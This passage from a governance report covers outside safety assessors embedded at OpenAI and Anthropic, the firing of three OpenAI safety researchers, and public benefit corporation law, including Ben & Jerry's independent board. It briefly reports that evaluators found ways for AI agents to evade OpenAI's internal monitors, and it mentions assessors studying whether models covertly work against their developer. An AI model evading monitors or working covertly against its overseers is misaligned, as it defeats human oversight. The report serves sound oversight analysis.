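Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR now works with both companies. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines models' internal workings.

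| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
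| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and employees | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, with nothing about internal-only models |
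| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's terms are broader. METR's staff have company computers and office space, and only customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld text. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

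OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them.

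Critics said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The best evidence comes from one of the assessors, Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

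Restrictions on what Transluce can publish matter most for models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will examine at least one of these but can't publish any results about it, even if it finds a serious flaw. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also a model that only OpenAI's staff used.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published in September called for time to fix problems before they become public. A short delay is standard practice for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety tests are poor, since that gives attackers very little to use. METR had asked developers to accept timely publication, and nothing announced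 about its agreement with Anthropic mentions a right to delay.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, nor any given at the direction of the leading developers' employees, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so its finances could withstand the loss of a company's goodwill. Transluce is also unpaid for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

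Even an evaluator that needs no money from AI developers depends on them for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the design of the process, which offered participants a "silent exit option". It said the same need had given it "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions. Because the companies choose their own evaluators, an organization with a reputation for being difficult may get fewer invitations.

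Goodfire has the most complicated position. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, its main audience, but it is weak outside scrutiny.

The companies also have conflicts to worry about. Reuters reported that they had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organizations and not just individuals, METR could no longer compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and few other groups have the experience to replace it.

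### A finding that OpenAI acted on

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

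The researchers deserve only part of the credit for this change. OpenAI had its own strong reason to improve monitoring because it had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on the day they started, and it was already expanding the system while they worked. The company said the findings helped strengthen its safeguards, which is plausible because the researchers gave it specific weaknesses to fix.

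CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that they have not checked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo and Transluce in November are better in this respect, because both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

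A lack of time constrains assessors as much as secrecy does. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices for its separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the team had so much material it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

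### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders also said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. The company generally keeps employment matters private and gave no details.

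Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said nobody explained what he had said or when, or put anything in writing, according to posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

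Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still send it a document without permission, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against an employee who has become a nuisance. Knowing what the three shared, and whether anyone had approved it, would largely settle the question. OpenAI has reasons not to publish those details, including the researchers' privacy, but without them nobody outside the company can check its most serious allegation.

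Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so so far. It signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, although the agreement was narrower than METR wanted.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Suppose an assessor asks an engineer whether a monitor was running during a particular test. The engineer knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety groups, but not exactly what they did wrong. The engineer's safest course is to say as little as possible. A company that wanted candid answers would need to tell its staff clearly what they may share.

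Under OpenAI's November terms, Apollo may talk freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, so an approved engineer at least knows that the conversation is allowed. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would probably deter someone with a complaint about a manager. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

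Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. With that access, an assessor could come across a problem without anyone having to report it.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the engineer said that someone had switched the monitor off to save time, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log. This requirement is sensible because employees can be mistaken, but OpenAI holds most of the logs, and Apollo sees only those that OpenAI has agreed to provide. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer had said.

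### Getting findings to people who can act

METR could tell the public that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, but it could not delay Anthropic's next model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the power to delay a model, though it has no known staff of its own to assess whether a delay is needed.

OpenAI's Expert Council thought adult mode would harm people but could only advise against it. Zico Kolter reads the Safety and Security Committee's remit as covering users' mental health, which would have allowed the committee to block the release. OpenAI has not said whether the council's objection reached the committee.

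Transluce's agreement does give it a route to the SSC. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including any about the internal model that Transluce can't discuss publicly. If OpenAI's managers refuse Transluce access, it can take the dispute to the committee. The findings will give Kolter and his colleagues a rare source of evidence about OpenAI's models that OpenAI's employees did not write.

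In the earlier example of a three-month delay, the safety staff warned the board themselves. If their managers had stopped the memo, an assessor who had seen the same test results could have told the SSC, which could have held the model back. An assessor watching OpenAI's hacking tests in late June could likewise have told Kolter about the agents' message board before staff resumed the tests on 7 July, and the committee would have had the chance to decide whether to let them continue.

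An assessor can give such a warning only if assigned to the work where the problem occurs. OpenAI's managers agree the scope of each assessment, and Transluce's assessment covers tests of alignment but not of hacking ability. Agents could break out of another team's experiment during those six weeks without Transluce seeing anything to report.

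## Public benefit companies and independent boards outside AI

The oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are only a few years old. Companies outside AI have used the PBC form since 2013, and for 25 years the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that could overrule its owner on some matters. Most of these companies, though, are tiny compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Venture capital for public benefit corporations

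Conventional investors will put money into PBCs. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) searched Delaware's full list of PBCs for those that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. They found 295 companies, which had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Nine of the ten investors involved in the most funding were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

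They put in less of it, however, and the gap widened as companies matured:

| Funding stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

Dorff and colleagues compared 345 funding rounds by PBCs with 21,984 rounds by other companies. The PBCs still raised less after the researchers adjusted for funding stage, company age, industry and year.

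This doesn't show that becoming a PBC costs a founder money. Founders who choose the form may want slower growth or run businesses that need less capital. The sample could also understate a real penalty. It includes only PBCs that raised money and compares them only with other companies whose investors had funded at least one PBC, so it leaves out investors who refuse to fund PBCs.

About a third of the PBCs sold mainly to consumers, but they received half the investment. One explanation is that investors value PBC status as marketing, because shoppers may pay more for products from a company with a mission. The study couldn't separate this from other explanations, and it concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary consideration for investors.

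That conclusion probably also applies to AI. Anthropic's public offering raised about 30 times as much as all 295 companies together had raised in seven years, and its buyers were presumably paying for Claude's prospects regardless of their views on section 365. But the largest single round in the study was $300 million, so the study can't show how investors behave when a mission might cost them billions.

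### Reports and conduct

Many early benefit corporations failed to report on their public benefit as required, the one duty that outsiders could easily check. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, gathered data by hand and found that fewer than 10% had complied. The figure is old, and some of those companies may have been too small to have a lawyer who knew about the rule. But six years later, Dorff and colleagues found that state officials had shown little interest in enforcing it. xAI's missing reports were therefore fairly typical.

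It is much harder to find out whether the PBC form changes what companies do. A company whose founders care about pollution is more likely to become a PBC, so a finding that PBCs pollute less wouldn't show that the form was responsible. A convincing study would need companies that became PBCs for reasons unrelated to their values, and there can't be many of those. Dorff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a PBC is sincere or uses its mission as advertising.

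Legal scholars have given reasons to expect the PBC form to have a small effect. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, concluded that, apart from requiring a stated purpose, the form does little to change who controls a company. If the same stockholders elect the same directors, those directors will probably make similar decisions. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, argued that limitations in the statute's default rules undermine a PBC's commitment to its mission. A company can add stricter rules to its charter, as OpenAI did with the safety-only clause, but then the constraint on directors comes from the charter rather than the statute.

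### The first ruling on directors' duties

For 13 years no Delaware court issued a written decision on what a PBC's directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes. Nobody has published a count of the lawsuits that stockholders settled or dropped. The small number of rulings doesn't prove that directors were balancing interests well, because Delaware's rules allow few stockholders to sue and leave them little to win.

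The first decision, on 29 July 2026, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It was one of the better-funded education companies in Dorff and colleagues' sample. MPower had tried to raise equity in late 2024 and failed, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A special committee of its board then approved a financing that gave control to two of its largest lenders. Stockholders sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

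When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1980s case, requires them to seek the best price for stockholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026) that this rule does not govern the conduct of public benefit corporation directors, because the law requires them to balance price against other interests. The court left open whether such sales should still be reviewed more closely than everyday decisions. The stockholders lost because section 365 protects informed, disinterested directors, and the stockholders had not alleged enough to overcome that protection.

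The ruling helps a board protect its company's mission from a rich buyer. The directors of an AI company organized as a PBC could turn down a bid like Elon Musk's for Twitter if they considered the buyer reckless.

But the case did not involve any sacrifice for the public. As Meredith Ervine pointed out on the DealLawyers.com blog, the stockholders complained about the committee's search for better offers and their own losses, not about how it had weighed the interests of students or anyone else. The court also suggested that a separate protection Delaware recently added would have defeated their claims even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation. No Delaware court has yet had to decide whether a board neglected its public benefit.

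### Veeva's conversion and Etsy's retreat

In early 2021, Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first publicly traded company to convert to a PBC. Its general counsel, Josh Faddis, had met its 20 largest investors beforehand and described the reaction of many of them as "almost pent-up demand", according to the National Law Review.

Holders of 99% of the votes supported the change. According to Mondaq, Veeva had about 15 million special shares with ten votes each and about 136 million ordinary shares. The special shares therefore carried just over half the votes, enough to win by themselves, but for the total to reach 99%, nearly all the ordinary stockholders must have voted yes too.

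They had little reason to object. Faddis told ImpactAlpha that Veeva "didn't view it as a trade off in financial performance". Its executives hoped that customers such as Pfizer and Moderna would trust it more with sensitive clinical trial data. Soon afterwards Veeva reported record customer bookings for the second quarter in a row, but its share price had already risen 14-fold since 2013, so the conversion probably wasn't the cause. Veeva is still a PBC. Its experience shows that investors will accept PBC status at a thriving company whose managers say it costs nothing, which is much easier than accepting a three-month delay that costs $2 billion.

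Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, faced a similar choice at a worse time. It was a certified B Corp, which is easy to confuse with a benefit corporation. B Corp certification is a private label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its standards. It is not a legal form and does not by itself change directors' duties, but B Lab requires companies to change their legal documents to keep it. Etsy, a Delaware corporation, had to become a PBC by December 2017 to stay certified.

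Etsy had listed its shares in 2015, and by 2017 it had business troubles and faced an activist investor campaign. It gave up the label, calling conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". This was fair, since no listed company had converted and Delaware then required approval from two-thirds of the stock. Investor pressure was probably also a reason, because investors who already wanted better results from Etsy were unlikely to vote for a duty to consider other people's interests.

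Veeva's investors were happy when it became a PBC, while Etsy backed out of converting at a time when its investors were dissatisfied. If that pattern is common, comparing PBCs' profits with other companies' profits will be biased in favor of PBCs, because struggling companies don't convert.

### What Ben & Jerry's independent board could do

Ben & Jerry's is better evidence about a costly disagreement. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999, its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Fortune (2026) reported that Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, on the condition that an independent board would oversee the brand's social mission.

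The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and nine went to independent directors who elected their own successors. Only a majority of those directors could have one of them removed. Fried and Reiter went through the contracts and found that the board had three main powers:

- primary responsibility for preserving and extending the brand's historical social mission
- a veto over licensing and other uses of the trademark that a majority reasonably thought would damage the "essential integrity of the brand"
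- control over corporate giving, including contributions to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation that reached about $5 million a year

Unilever kept all other powers. It owned all the stock, controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two of the board's members, and through the chief executive it controlled the staff and the website. The independent directors were harder to remove than Anthropic's trustees, but they controlled much less of the company than OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

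For two decades the arrangement seemed to work, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The best example is from 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. This is the board's own account, from a later lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons for its decision. If the account is right, an independent board stopped an owner from making a cut it wanted. No one has publicly shown that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done as much.

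### The dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory

The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger said he couldn't comply, because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live.

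On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Its chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had that sentence added without the board's agreement. The directors didn't control the company's website, so they had to complain to NBC.

The directors said the decision was part of protecting the social mission. Fried and Reiter disagree, arguing that the mission historically covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". Their reading is too narrow, because the same articles, which they quote in a footnote, say the mission seeks to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". A board could reasonably read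 that as covering the West Bank, though it would be just as reasonable for an owner to object that few subjects are more partisan.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had a veto over the trademark, but Unilever went ahead without them. Zinger had been a licensee whose contract was about to expire, and the settlement made him an owner the directors couldn't control.

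### What it cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week and warned that rising commodity prices would cut its margins. Gioino's figure also reflects other news that affected the share price over those months.

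Some other effects of the Ben & Jerry's dispute look larger than they were. State pension funds sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever securities, by Gioino's count, but when a fund sells shares to another investor, the company itself pays nothing. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but the dispute was at most one of several pressures on him. He had just led a failed bid for a GSK business, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined his board.

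The direct costs are easier to establish. Unilever faced Zinger's lawsuit, two class actions and an official investigation in Israel, and a US securities suit that a court dismissed. In July 2022, the independent directors sued over the transfer to Zinger. To settle, Unilever promised $5 million over two years to human rights groups and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. Those sums are trivial for Unilever. The years of conflict with its subsidiary were probably worse, but nobody can reliably estimate their cost.

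### The end of the old board

The settlement led to another dispute. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board, could choose which groups received the $5 million, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that the company had acted reasonably. That November the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld the payments and blocked four attempts to speak publicly about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, accusing its trustees of resisting an audit.

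In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake. Magnum's new nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors removed Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the board's eight members had left by late January 2026, leaving only the two connected to the owners.

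The former directors challenged the new rules in their existing lawsuit, and in March the foundation won permission to join it. Magnum replied that it had only brought Ben & Jerry's into line with the merger agreement and normal corporate practice, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

On 21 August a federal judge dismissed much of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Several claims about corporate control and money survived. Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement, according to Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in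 corporate saga* (2026).

By October the founders of Ben & Jerry's were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum said the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

### Whether investors should be able to remove guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue for letting investors remove the guardians of a company's social mission, using Ben & Jerry's as their main example. They reason that a company can pay managers for raising profits, but can't easily measure or reward a benefit to society because social missions are vague. Guardians also lose nothing when their decisions cost investors money. If nobody outside the group can replace them, they may start expensive fights they are unlikely to win, and damage both the mission and the company.

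Fried and Reiter concede much of the obvious objection that guardians whom investors can dismiss will protect the mission only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Cohen was angrier about what happened to the old board. According to Quartz, he told CNBC that Magnum claimed to be "future-proofing the board of directors when they're actually dismantling it".

The events of 2021 give Fried and Reiter a good deal of support. The independent directors risked none of their own money and started a dispute over a product whose trademark belonged to someone else. If Unilever could have dismissed them, they might have backed off or sought a compromise. Zinger would probably have kept selling ice cream, but under a license that could expire, and the board might still exist.

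But the directors failed mainly because they had too little power, which is a different problem from having too much protection. Unilever owned the business, so it could defeat them by transferring the rights, without removing anyone. If the directors had been able to block the transfer in practice, the license would have run out at the end of 2022 and they would have got at least part of what they wanted, at Unilever's expense. That would have hurt investors, but it would not have been the "double trouble" that Fried and Reiter describe.

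The Waterbury factory is evidence against removal rights. If Unilever could have dismissed the board, the board would have had much less bargaining power in 2008, and the factory might well have closed. An argument for removal rights has to count successes like this one as well as the public disaster, but they are harder to find because neither side has a reason to publicize them. Fried and Reiter knew of no examples beyond their three companies, and two of those are famous because their arrangements broke down.

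Ben & Jerry's conduct since the old directors left partly tests the objection. In 2026 the brand criticized the Trump administration over mail-in voting and promoted a new flavor with a "Fudge Fascism" campaign in Washington, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). An owner will evidently tolerate quite sharp politics when they suit the brand and help sell ice cream. Cohen asked whether Ben & Jerry's would still take stands "that not everybody agrees with". A harder question is whether it would take a stand that Magnum disagreed with, and since January Magnum has been able to replace anyone in a position to take one.

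The balance of risks is different for AI. An overly timid guardian at an ice cream company leaves some worthy causes without a sponsor, but at an AI company, people who never bought a share could be badly hurt. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat to humanity, but say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove.

A contract could give the right to remove guardians to a court or an independent arbitrator instead of investors. Guardians could then be removed for acting outside their mission, but not merely for costing the company money. At Ben & Jerry's, the arbitrator would have faced a hard decision about whether the boycott fell within a mission that was both international and nonpartisan, but that decision would not have depended on Unilever's share price.
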